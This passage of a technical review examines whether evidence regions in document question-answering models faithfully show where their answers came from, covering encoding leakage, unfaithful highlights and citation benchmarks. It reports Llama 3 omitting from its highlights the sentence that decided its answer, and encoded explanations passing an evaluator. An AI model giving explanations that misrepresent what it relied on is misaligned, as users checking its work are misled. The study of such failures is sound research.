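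One pixel of a handwritten digit gives very little information about which digit it is, yet the predictor was right 96.0 percent of the time. The selector had in effect classified the digit, and the two networks had learned a code in which the pixel's position stood for the answer. Jethani and colleagues then trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels, so it could not learn the code. On the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4 percent of the time, about as often as chance.

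The usual preference for small explanations makes this worse. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than input features, the best solution under a size penalty selects at most one feature. In another method they trained, selecting a few pixels or none signalled the digits 1 and 7.

An empty selection can therefore carry an answer. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a small example in which the label is the sum of two numbers, each 0 or 1. The selector follows a rule:

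- If both numbers are 1, it shows the first.
- If only one of them is 1, it shows the second.
- If both are 0, it shows nothing.

A predictor that has learned the rule gets the sum right every time. When it sees nothing, the sum is 0.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a definition. Let v be the selected region, a its contents, y the answer, and E = 1 the event that the selector chose v. The explanation is encoding if, for some set of selections that occurs with positive probability,

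p(y | contents of v are a, E = 1) ≠ p(y | contents of v are a)

The right-hand side is what can be inferred about the answer from the region's contents alone. The left-hand side also uses the fact that the selector picked this region. If the two differ, the selector's choice carries information about the answer beyond what the region contains.

The digit code is position-based encoding, one of three kinds that Puli and colleagues describe. In prediction-based encoding, the selector picks text that suggests the right answer but is about something else. Their example is a film review that begins "My day was terrible" and goes on to call the film "not great". Highlighting "terrible" conveys that the review is negative, although the word describes the day. Similarly, if a question asks for the total on an invoice without tax, a box on the subtotal shows the right number. CoExVQA's first-match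 reference regions encourage such boxes.

The remaining kind leaves out the text that determines where to look. Imagine an invoice that gives its total in both euros and dollars, with a note at the foot that payment is due in euros. A network could use the note to place its box on the euro amount. The decoder would read the amount correctly and the box would look sensible to the user, but it would leave out the note that determined which amount was right. Puli and colleagues found this behaviour in Llama 3, a language model, using short film reviews. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives before it. The model was prompted to include all the words it relied on. It usually highlighted the adjective that applied to the film, but on more than 70 percent of the data it left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

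By a strict standard, almost any useful locator leaks information. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected contents. A network that searches a page for the total can hardly meet this condition, since changing a label outside the box may move the box. The leak is often harmless or even useful. For example, a box around one of twenty amounts shows the user which one the model took to be the total. The leak becomes a problem when the contents of the box wouldn't support the answer alone, especially when the box is empty.

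### Masks, crops and the room for a code

CoExVQA's two variants differ in how much the decoder can learn from the choice of region. The mask variant leaves the box's contents in place on the page, so the decoder can detect the box's position, width and height. DocVXQA's masked page preserves the same kind of information. Even a blank box has a visible position if blank paper looks different from the fill used for the hidden area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the class of an image.

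The crop variant enlarges the box's contents to full size, which removes the box's position but leaves some trace of its size and shape. Letters from a small box come out larger than letters from a big one. Pix2Struct also adapts its grid of patches to the proportions of the image, so a wide crop may produce a different grid from a tall one. If the software instead stretches every crop to the proportions of the page, it distorts the letters in a way that depends on the box's shape. A blank crop has no letters, so the decoder has little to use beyond the proportions of the grid.

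A code may be harder to learn in document question answering than in the digit experiment. That experiment had only ten digits, and L2X was not trained to select the right place. Answers in DocVQA can be almost any string, and CoExVQA's box losses train the box to move towards a reference region. DocVXQA offers some evidence of the difficulty. Its version trained with only the answer loss and a size penalty closely resembles the digit experiment, but its accuracy was only 0.19, and an effective code would have kept accuracy high. CoExVQA's mask variant reaches an accuracy of only 0.10 on DocVQA, against 0.34 for the crop, so the position that the mask preserves can't be helping much.

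A code for a limited set of answers is more plausible. Even if the edges of a box could fall only on the borders of a 20 by 26 grid of patches, there would be 73,710 possible boxes, about eleven times the number of invoice providers in PFL-DocVQA. The position and size of a box could therefore, in principle, identify the provider. Such a code could arise by accident. If invoices from one company tend to produce boxes in an unusual spot, the mask variant's decoder could learn the association from the training data.

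Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for partial codes of this sort in text classifiers. They trained another network to predict a classifier's decision from the highlighted positions alone, without the words. For the method of Lei and colleagues, this network was right 69.1 percent of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50 percent, and 41.4 percent on news topics, where chance is 25 percent. For the method of Jain and colleagues, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2 and 35.4 percent. Separate training seems to have reduced the leak on these two datasets without removing it, but on a dataset of medical evidence the separately trained method leaked more. The result shows that the predictors could have used the pattern of highlighted positions, but as Jacovi and Goldberg note, it doesn't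 prove that they did.

Tests for encoding can also miss it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes highlights built to encode the predicted label of a film review. With only ten tokens, they scored 83.7 percent under EVAL-X, high enough to pass as genuine. This can happen because, as Puli and colleagues prove, only the highest possible EVAL-X score guarantees an explanation without encoding. Below that maximum, an explanation with encoding can outscore one without it.

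### Coordinates written as text

With general-purpose models that write coordinates, there is no need for a hidden code, because the whole page stays available while the model writes the answer. Asking for the box before the answer changes less than one might expect. The probability of the model's output then factors as

p(box, answer | page, question) = p(box | page, question) · p(answer | box, page, question)

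The page appears in both factors on the right. The box coordinates are a few more tokens that the model may use or ignore, and they don't hide any of the page from it. A model can therefore output a box on the letterhead and then read the total at the foot of the page.

Ordinary training does little to tie the answer to the predicted box, because the token-by-token loss never compares the answer with the text inside that box. Indrehus and colleagues contrast such models with Visual CoT, a model for photographs that crops the image to its predicted box before answering. They consider Visual CoT faithful by construction.

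The answer and the box may still agree because both depend on the same internal record of where the text is. In that case, a well-placed box is some evidence that the model found the right line. But the box would look the same if the model had already known the answer and searched the page for a matching string.

### Ways to be right without the evidence

The simplest case is a frequent answer, which a model can guess without using the highlighted text. Most of DocVQA's pages come from five industries, and a question about the company on a tobacco document has few likely answers. Questions about years or units and yes-or-no questions also have few likely answers. An amount such as 262.05 is almost impossible to guess this way, so the risk of a correct guess varies greatly by question type.

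A model may also remember a document, or others like it, from training. If the crop is blank, only the question can trigger the memory. "Who is the president of First National Johnstown?", a question from DocVQA, points to a specific bank and perhaps a single page, whereas "What is the total?" fits any invoice. If the crop shows part of a logo or an unusual typeface, that could be enough to identify a supplier. PFL-DocVQA has about 18 pages per provider on average, so a model could memorize many providers' names and addresses. Experiments on hidden text and unseen suppliers are needed to find out how often this happens.

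Sometimes the box contains a single number, and the decoder gives it as the answer because it has no other choice. The answer does come from the highlighted text, but the text doesn't show that the number is the total. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure, which they call the dominant selector, in which the selecting network has already determined the answer and passes on text that will lead the predictor to the same result. The decoder then only repeats a choice made by the network that placed the box, and the reasons for that choice remain inside that network.

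A box can also cut off part of the answer, leaving the decoder to complete it. In one of CoExVQA's published examples, the question is who a slip is from, and the box cuts off the top of the signature. The model still correctly answers "CHRIS". The visible parts of the letters may have been enough, or the decoder may have filled in a common name. Clipped digits are harder to recover because a missing digit has up to ten possible values, while a half-visible name may have only one likely completion. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that a 7 cut off at the edge of a box may look like a 1.

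Finally, an oversized box can contain the answer without singling it out. For a printed amount 100 units wide and 20 high, CoExVQA's average area ratio of 19.5 would give a box of about 390 by 100 units, nearly half the width of the page and four lines high. Such a box could include the tax, the subtotal, a second copy of the total or the amount written out in words. It could even miss the reference region entirely and still contain enough information for the decoder to answer correctly. The extra context may well help the decoder, but the user sees only that the answer came from somewhere in those four lines.

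### How common could it be? An illustrative calculation

The share of correct answers with a misplaced box depends on three rates. Let h be the share of pages where the box lands on the answer, r the share of those where the model reads it correctly, and g the share of misses where the model gets the answer right anyway. Then

share of correct answers with a misplaced box = (1 − h)g / (hr + (1 − h)g)

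The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the box lands on the answer on 60 percent of pages and the model reads it correctly on 90 percent of those, which gives correct answers on 54 percent of all pages. If guesses are right on 5 percent of the pages where the box misses the answer, they add 2 percent of all pages, and 2 out of 56 correct answers, or 3.6 percent, have a misplaced box. If guesses are right on 40 percent of those pages, as they might be with familiar suppliers, they add 16 percent, and the share is 16 out of 70, or 23 percent. The table repeats the calculation for boxes that land on the answer less or more often, with reading accuracy still at 90 percent.

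| Boxes on the answer | Guesses right on 5% of misses: accuracy | Share of correct answers with a misplaced box | Guesses right on 40% of misses: accuracy | Share of correct answers with a misplaced box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 55% | 51% |
| 60% | 56% | 3.6% | 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.6% | 85% | 4.7% |

In the middle row, better guessing raises accuracy by 14 points but leaves the highlighted boxes unchanged. The boxes therefore become a less reliable guide to where correct answers came from, though someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

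The rates are unlikely to be independent in practice. A familiar invoice layout should make it easier both to guess the answer and to place the box. CoExVQA's average coverage is 0.76 on the uniform invoices of PFL-DocVQA and 0.37 on DocVQA. A high guess rate may therefore often come with well-placed boxes, which keeps the share down.

Because CoExVQA's average coverage for good answers on DocVQA is 0.70, at most 30 percent of those answers can have a box that misses the reference region entirely. The true figure is lower if many boxes cover only part of the region.

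The calculation counts only misplaced boxes, but the model can also guess the right answer when the box is on the right text. Suppose that on 40 percent of pages, wherever the box lands, the model answers correctly and could have done so without the highlighted text. If its overall accuracy is 70 percent, those pages would account for 57 percent of its correct answers, more than twice the share with a misplaced box.

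Older models for photographs had a similarly large problem. Reich and Schultz (2024) note in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that if a correct answer always required the relevant part of the image, accuracy could never exceed the share of well-grounded answers. They applied the three-run test from the earlier work on photographs to the LXMERT model. On one dataset, LXMERT answered 70 percent of questions correctly, but only 24 percent of its answers, right or wrong, were well grounded. About seven in ten of its correct answers failed the test. Questions about photographs often have only a few plausible answers, such as a colour or "yes", so models should guess amounts and names on documents correctly much less often.

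## Failures seen in individual documents

Indrehus and colleagues published six CoExVQA predictions in which the box misses the answer or cuts off part of it. The table shows four of them.

| Question | Highlighted region | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the total bill amount?" | No readable text | "$1,000.00" | "262.05" |
| "After what step is the ASET (age, sex, ethnicity, type) Tacker?" | Little or nothing relevant to the question | "10" | "Purchase Patterns" |
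| "What is the name present in the letter drop?" | A plausible but wrong line | "Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi" | "PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A." |
| "Who is this slip from?" | A signature with its upper part cut off | "CHRIS" | "Chris" |

The first three answers are wrong, so none of them shows a model being right for the wrong reason. All three are examples of misplaced evidence, and the bill is also an example of invention.

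It isn't clear where the "10" came from. The decoder could have produced it from the question alone, since steps often have numbers, or the box could have contained a printed 10. Indrehus and colleagues describe the answer as irrelevant but don't trace its source.

In the letter, the model probably took its answer from the highlighted box, but the right name was at the top of the page. The answer breaks off at "Testi", presumably because the edge of the box cut through the word "Testing", and a decoder that was guessing would more likely have finished the word. The question may have contributed to the error, because "letter drop" is unclear and a cigarette brand is also a name.

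The model may have guessed "CHRIS" from a few strokes, but it also correctly answered "Page Callaham" and "Mr. John A. Welch" from two other clipped boxes. A decoder could hardly have guessed those full names, so enough of the text was probably visible to read them.

### Correct answers with the wrong region

The clearest published cases of a correct answer with a bad region come from general-purpose models working on CiteVQA's long documents. In one case, mentioned earlier, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B's answer got full marks although the crops it cited were blank or incomplete. On the same question, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview placed one box slightly off target and another almost exactly right.

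Where the crops are blank, Qwen most likely found the right passage but wrote the wrong coordinates. It is unlikely to have guessed the answers, because when Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA, they put the candidate questions to this same Qwen model without any document and discarded those it could answer. The model also had the document's pages as input when it produced the answer and the boxes.

GPT-5.4 made a less noticeable error when asked for the hourly rates of two roles in each optional extra year of a contract. It gave all ten rates correctly, from $170 to $194 for Technical Lead and from $147 to $167 for Programmer. It can't have guessed ten such figures, and it even named the right table, "Contract Optional Years" in Appendix A. But it put the box on a different pricing table, which has $145 where the right one has $170. Someone who checked the answer against the box might replace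 a correct figure with a wrong one.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) argue in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* that having to write coordinates at all is part of the problem, and both cases fit this argument. In their example, the question about a 24-page document is which alloy the internal contact pins are made of. Qwen3-VL-8B answers correctly whether it gives its evidence as coordinates or as a word-for-word quotation, which separate software then matches to a block on the page. Across six open models, switching to quotations raised the share of necessary evidence found from at most 8 percent to between 26 and 47 percent. The models could often quote the right passage when they couldn't give its position. But neither a quotation nor a box proves that the model relied on the passage.

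In DocVXQA's "$180,000" example, which doesn't involve coordinates, the question is "What is the total amount?" Souibgui and colleagues masked the page using five explanation methods, including their own, and had the model answer from what remained visible. The model answered correctly with every method except the gradient-based Grad-CAM. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the model would give any single visible number as the total.

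A region that misses the reference may still support the answer. In one example from *VisProve* (2026), which deals with scientific papers, the answer to a ranking question is correct, but its box is on the text beside a chart instead of on the chart. If that text states the ranking, the box is good evidence. *VisProve* cautions that valid support may exist outside the annotated regions. The annotation can also be wrong. De Grandis and colleagues found incorrect boxes and wrong page references in the validation data of DUDE, a human-annotated dataset.

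### Kinds of misplaced region

Ma and colleagues sort bad citations by position. The box may be on the wrong page, on the wrong element of the right page (an element being a whole paragraph, table or figure), or on the right element but badly drawn. To separate the last two, they use IoU together with a more lenient measure:

overlap = shared area / area of the smaller box

A box on the right page counts as citing the wrong element if its IoU is below 0.3 and its overlap is below 0.5. The 300 by 60 box in the earlier example, drawn around a 100 by 20 amount, has an IoU of only 0.11 but an overlap of 1, so it counts as badly drawn.

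This scheme groups a box on a blank margin with a box on a neighbouring price table. For someone checking an answer, the region's contents matter more.

| Contents of the region | Example | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The bill answered with "$1,000.00" | The region plainly gives no support |
| Unrelated material | The ASET question answered with "10" | The mismatch is usually visible |
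| A believable but wrong line or table | GPT-5.4's price table | The region may seem to confirm or refute the answer |
| Part of the answer | The clipped signature | The person has to look just outside the box |
| The answer without its label | A mask showing only "$180,000" | The number is there, but not what it refers to |
| Only some of the places needed | A plot without its legend, in *VisProve* | The person can't complete the reasoning |

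A region can belong in more than one row. For example, a box that contains half of a wrong amount is both clipped and misleading.

### What counts as readable

"No readable text" can mean that a person can't read anything in the region, that OCR software finds no characters there, or that the model can't make out the text at the resolution it receives. These three tests can give different results for the same region.

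People can read things that OCR misses. DocVQA's annotators copied the answers from the page, so at least one person could read each of them. But when Indrehus and colleagues ran two OCR programs on the validation set, for 7.4 percent of the questions neither program produced a line that matched the answer. The failures they show include a stamp on a page where most of the text is upside down. Some mismatches may have a different cause, such as an answer that continues on a second line, but a region can contain text even when an OCR program finds none there.

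The opposite error is also possible, especially when the OCR software is itself a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a bug that left blank pages out of the training data for olmOCR2, a document transcription model. The model then invented text when given a blank page. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues compared five open vision-language models with two traditional OCR programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The vision-language models made errors that the traditional programs didn't, such as getting stuck repeating text or writing in the wrong script. When the researchers altered characters on the page, all five models strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional program.

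*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes how vision-language models silently correct imperfect text while transcribing it. A fluent transcript is therefore weak evidence that an answer region contains that text, or any text. A traditional OCR program is a safer way to check.

The model's resolution also matters. When Indrehus and colleagues supplied the reference region, the crop version of CoExVQA gave exactly the right answer 78 percent of the time, and the mask version 28 percent. Both inputs contained the same words, but the crop enlarged them. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so enlargement may not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains most of it. Text that a person can read easily in the original scan may be illegible to a model that processes the whole page in 512 patches.

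Ma and colleagues tested the effect of resolution directly by shrinking the pages they gave to Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B.

| Pixels per page, at most | Answer score (out of 100) | Crucial evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 72.3 | 11.3% |
| Half as many | 66.8 | 4.2% |
| A quarter as many | 53.5 | 1.6% |

At the lowest resolution, lowercase letters in 10-point type on a letter-size page are about three pixels high. Halving the pixels lowered the model's answer score by less than a tenth but reduced the number of correctly placed boxes by more than half. So at some resolutions, a model can still read a page well enough to answer but places its boxes much less accurately.

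In one DocVXQA example, a form gives the delivery point as "phipps bend". One version of the model answered "philips bank" from both the full page and the masked page. Another answered "miops Reid" from the full page and "shipping pound" from the masked page. The annotator could read the print, but the model apparently read only part of it and filled in the rest, often with more familiar words. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for this kind of error that uses documents degraded by blur, low contrast or covered text. It tests whether models can tell which visual information is reliable and answer accordingly.

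A region that fails all three tests may still contain information. For example, a logo without letters can be reasonable evidence for a question about who sent an invoice. To conclude that CoExVQA's decoder got nothing from a crop, one would want the crop to be uniform, or nearly so, not just free of text.

### Empty regions that are the right evidence

If someone asks whether a form is signed and it isn't, the best evidence is the empty signature line. The same is true of an unticked box on a questionnaire or an empty field for a middle name. A rule that treats every region without text as an error would wrongly count these cases as failures.

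Checkboxes are a common source of such questions, and *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025) introduces CheckboxQA, a benchmark of how well models read them. An unticked box has an outline, but OCR software that looks only for characters may return nothing for it.

The region still has to show what is missing, so for an unsigned form it should include the printed word "Signature" as well as the empty space. A tight crop of the space alone looks the same as a crop of the margin, and neither a user nor CoExVQA's decoder could tell an unsigned form from a misplaced region. For a pair of checkboxes labelled "Yes" and "No", the region should include both, because an empty "Yes" box doesn't show whether the person ticked "No" or skipped the question.

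The methods described earlier are poorly suited to questions whose evidence is an empty space. DocVXQA discards patches with almost no variation, so it would keep the word "Signature" and delete the empty space beside it. CoExVQA finds its reference regions by searching for the answer as a string. If the recorded answer to "Is the form signed?" were "no", the search could accept a line reading "Invoice no. 4471", and training would then move the box towards the invoice number.

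Some absences have no location in the document. If a contract never mentions a late fee, the evidence is the whole contract, and the correct output is an answer with no box. General-purpose models can leave out the box, but CoExVQA can't. Ma and colleagues count a correct answer without a box as a failure, grouping it with boxes on the wrong page. That is reasonable for CiteVQA, where every question has at least one piece of crucial evidence, but it would be wrong for questions about absence. DUDE includes unanswerable questions, but it has reference boxes only for answers that appear word for word in the document.

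### What chosen examples can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. GPT-5.4 gave ten correct rates but placed its box on the wrong table, so a correct answer from a leading model doesn't guarantee a correct citation. Examples also show what form an error takes, which an average can't.

Individual examples can't show how often a failure occurs, because researchers picked them to illustrate a point. Ma and colleagues set Qwen's blank crops beside a good citation from Gemini to make the contrast clear. Indrehus and colleagues chose six misplaced or clipped boxes from a validation set of 4,955 questions. None of the six combines a correct answer with a blank box, but that is very weak evidence that the combination is rare. If 1 percent of CoExVQA's 1,968 good answers had a blank box, there would be about 20 such cases, and a selection of six could easily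 include none.

A random sample would be much more informative. If someone drew 100 correct answers at random and found no blank boxes, the true rate would probably be below 3 percent, which is the usual 95 percent upper limit for such a result.

A failure that is obvious on a single page may not show up in benchmark scores. According to *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, fixing a bug in olmOCR2 and retraining the model left its benchmark scores unchanged.

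## Benchmarks that score the answer and the region together

Several research groups scored both answers and regions on many questions in 2025 and 2026, and all of them found that models give correct answers much more reliably than they mark where the answers are. Most of the groups published one average for answers and another for regions, which makes it harder to tell how often a model gets one right and the other wrong on the same question.

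### How CiteVQA identifies the evidence

Ma and colleagues built CiteVQA from 711 PDFs selected from more than 100 million, mostly from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The documents average 40.6 pages, and 451 are in English and 260 in Chinese. About half of the 1,897 questions concern a single document. For the rest, the model receives several documents, one or more of which contain the evidence.

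Software did almost all of the annotation. A parser divided each page into elements, such as paragraphs, tables and figures, and recorded a box for each. A language model then searched the elements for related facts and collected them into evidence packages. A model wrote a question and an answer from each package, using templates based on questions in existing datasets. Another model then had to answer each question from its package alone, to check that the evidence was sufficient.

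A package can also contain elements that the answer doesn't need. To find the necessary ones, Ma and colleagues hid one element at a time and asked a strong model the question again. If the model no longer gave the correct answer, they labelled the hidden element crucial evidence. They discarded any question without a crucial element.

Like the procedure of De Grandis and colleagues, this masking removes many repeated strings. If an answer appears twice, neither copy is crucial, because one stays readable when the other is masked. The question then stays in the benchmark only if it also depends on some other element. The masking shows what the annotating model needed, but it doesn't test whether models later evaluated on the benchmark rely on the regions they cite.

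### Strict Attributed Accuracy

The models under test write an answer and follow each piece of evidence with the coordinates of a box. The benchmark's main measure, Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), combines three scores:

- Ans is a score from 0 to 5 for the answer, which a judge model assigns by comparing it with the reference answer.
- Rec is the share of crucial elements that some predicted box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5.
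- Rel is a score from 0 to 5 for how well the cited regions support the answer. The judge model assigns it after looking at image crops of those regions.

For each question,

SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), and SAA = 0 otherwise.

A model's overall SAA is the percentage of questions on which it gets a 1. In one published example, the question is how much the energy gap of niobium dioxide widens between two states. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 and answered 0.26 electronvolts, but its boxes matched only half of the crucial evidence. That Rec of 0.5 was too low to pass on its own, but the judge gave the citations a 4, so the answer passed.

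The judge's opinion can therefore decide the result. GPT-5.4 passed at least 7 percent of all questions on that opinion alone. Its average Rec was 31.0 percent, so at most 52 percent of its answers can have reached 0.6, but 59.0 percent passed.

The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which was also one of the models under test. On 200 sampled questions, its average scores were within 0.16 points of those from human experts. This supports its average scores but not necessarily its SAA results, which depend on whether each individual score reaches 4. Two judges can have the same average while disagreeing about many individual answers.

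### Results for 20 models

The table shows nine of the 20 models. The first score column is the average Ans multiplied by 20, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answer score | Pages with crucial evidence found | Crucial elements found (Rec) | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4 |
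| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 90.3% | 27.4% | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 64.4% | 28.5% | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 49.1% | 11.6% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1% | 1.0% | 7.5 |

Answer quality is a poor guide to citation quality. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, but its SAA was less than a quarter as high.

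The Gemini models received the original PDFs, while most of the open models received page images shrunk to fit their context windows. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in input may account for part of the performance gap between open and proprietary models. It can't explain why Qwen3.6-Plus did so much worse than GPT-5.4, because both received full-resolution page images.

The strongest models in the table date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. All the models may also have seen some of these public PDFs in training, which could help them answer without helping them find the right place on the page.

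### Why the gap is not a rate

GPT-5.4's answer score is 28.1 points higher than its SAA. The answer score is an average grade, not the percentage of correct answers, so this gap is not the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly with bad evidence. An answer graded 3 counts as 60 points in the average even though it fails the SAA threshold, while an answer graded 4 meets the threshold but counts as only 80.

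Let m be the average grade from 0 to 5, and p the share of answers graded at least 4. For a given p, the average is highest if all the good answers get a 5 and all the others get a 3. It is lowest if the good answers get a 4 and the others get a 0. So if the judge gives whole-number grades,

4p ≤ m ≤ 5p + 3(1 − p)

and p must lie between (m − 3)/2 and m/4. It also can't exceed 1 or fall below the SAA. The share of questions with a good answer but no accepted evidence is p minus the SAA.

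| Model | Answer score minus SAA | Possible share of questions with a good answer but no accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 10.1 | 0 to 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.1 | 9 to 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 49.8 | 8 to 68% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.4 | 47 to 83% |

The published averages don't show whether the problem exists for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, although individual examples might. They do show that it is very common for Qwen3.6-Plus, since even at the bottom of the range, nearly three quarters of its good answers lacked accepted evidence.

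### What goes wrong in the failures

Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures, meaning all questions with an SAA of 0. Depending on the model, 34.8 to 51.7 percent of failures had a good answer but a box on the wrong page or element. Only 1.0 to 5.0 percent had a good answer with an imprecise box. In the rest, the answer was not good enough.

This allows a better estimate for GPT-5.4, which failed on 41 percent of the questions. If its failures split within the published ranges, it gave a good answer without accepted evidence on about 15 to 23 percent of all questions, or 20 to 28 percent of its good answers.

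The authors conclude that these models are citing the wrong evidence, not just drawing their boxes badly, but that may be too strong. A box counts as being on the wrong element if it has little overlap with any crucial element, whatever the reason. This includes a box on blank paper, and a box whose coordinates are three inches off even though the model found the right table. GPT-5.4's contract answer named the right table but boxed another, which could be either a wrong citation or a badly drawn box.

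Difficulty drawing regions is less likely to explain wrong pages, since the model only has to write one number. Some of these errors could still occur because the model gives the number printed on the page instead of the page's position in the file, which the prompt asks for.

### Complete evidence chains in DocScope

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly count how many correct answers come with good evidence and how many with bad. Their benchmark has 1,124 questions on 273 documents averaging 51 pages. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, but 13 human annotators marked the evidence. For each question, they recorded the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts in those regions and the answer. A model has to produce all four.

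An evidence chain is complete if it includes all the annotated pages, regions and facts. Among correct answers, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of complete chains, at 29 percent.

| Model | Correct answers | Complete chain | Pages and facts complete, regions incomplete | Pages, regions and facts all incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 468 | 29.1% | 28.4% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 530 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 14.2% |
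| Claude Opus 4.7 | 570 | 17.4% | 43.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 591 | 14.0% | 44.0% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 386 | 4.9% | 38.9% | 28.0% |

The other 71 percent of GPT-5.4's correct answers did not necessarily cite the wrong place, because the average question has four evidence regions and missing one makes the chain incomplete. A model that covered each region 75 percent of the time, independently, would cover all four only 32 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues describe the cases in the last column as completely unreliable, but a chain could end up there by missing one of several pages, along with that page's regions and facts.

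For every model in the table except GPT-5.4, the largest group has complete pages and facts but incomplete regions. Because these models stated the right facts and cited the right pages, they probably read the right passages but failed to box them all. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models can often quote a passage without being able to give its position.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank in opposite order on the two benchmarks. Gemini is well ahead on CiteVQA's joint score, while GPT-5.4 has twice Gemini's share of complete chains in DocScope. One likely reason is that CiteVQA's Rec requires a close fit, while DocScope tells its judge model to accept a region as covered however large the predicted box is. The Gemini models also had the advantage of receiving the original PDFs in CiteVQA.

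### Prompted boxes on forms, invoices and receipts

The BoundingDocs dataset, which Chen and colleagues used, is closer to everyday use, where most questions about an invoice don't involve searching through 40 pages. It combines 11 public collections, including invoices, forms, receipts and contracts, and has about 249,000 questions in eight languages. The table gives the results by model.

| Model and prompt | ANLS | Mean IoU |
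|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2.2B, question only | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| Qwen, question only | 0.691 | 0.048 |
| Qwen, with worked examples | 0.720 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, question only | 0.737 | 0.031 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the best answers, but its boxes were worse than those of the much smaller Qwen model. Adding worked examples to Qwen's prompt improved its answers but made its boxes slightly worse.

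Chen and colleagues didn't count answers and boxes together either, but their averages imply that at least 91 percent of Claude's answers that earned credit had a box below the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Its mean IoU was 0.031, so at most 6.2 percent of its boxes can have reached that threshold, and its ANLS was 0.737, so at least 73.7 percent of its answers must have earned some credit. The 91 percent figure holds even if every box that reached the threshold came with one of those answers. Some of the boxes below the threshold may have been close to the answer or much too large, and a mismatch in coordinate formats could have displaced others.

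*EXSTRUCTINY* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, with 304 requests on 110 documents, including forms, financial reports, slide decks and web pages. A request may ask for several values at once, such as the name and role of everyone who signed a form, and the model must give a page and a box for each value. About 41 percent of the requests ask for something that isn't in the document.

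Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with an average ANLS of 79.5 percent, the correct page for 84.3 percent of values, and a mean IoU of 14.4 percent. Its boxes were still often near the reference boxes, and it scored 74.8 percent on a measure of how close they were. But a box on the line below the correct one would also score well, so a high score doesn't mean that a person could safely use the box.

The closeness measure comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to score an answer on its location in the document as well as its wording. Their method locates the answer itself, so it also works for models that don't output a box.

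This kind of score can detect an invented answer, because an amount like "$1,000.00" can't be located on a bill that doesn't contain it. But the score can't show where a correct answer came from, since a guess also counts as grounded if it happens to appear on the page.

### CoExVQA's regions, grouped by answer quality

Indrehus and colleagues grouped CoExVQA's predictions on the DocVQA validation set by the quality of the answer.

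| ANLS of the answer | Questions | Mean coverage | Mean IoU | Mean area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 | 1,968 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 12.9 |
| From 0.5 to below 0.75 | 386 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 21.0 |
| Below 0.5 | 2,601 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 24.3 |

Correct answers have over five times the coverage of incorrect ones, and their boxes are about half as large relative to the reference region. The authors take this as confirmation that the explanations are faithful to the model's decisions. But a clean, simple page makes it easier both to place a box and to read the text, so good boxes and correct answers would tend to occur together even in a model whose answers didn't depend on its boxes. The better evidence for faithfulness is that CoExVQA's decoder receives only the crop.

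Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good answer either. When the researchers replaced Pix2Struct with a smaller model, Donut, average coverage barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, but accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

The table also can't show how many correct answers had a box in the wrong place. Let z be the share of the 1,968 correct answers whose box misses the reference region completely, and c the average coverage of the rest. Then

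(1 − z) · c = 0.70

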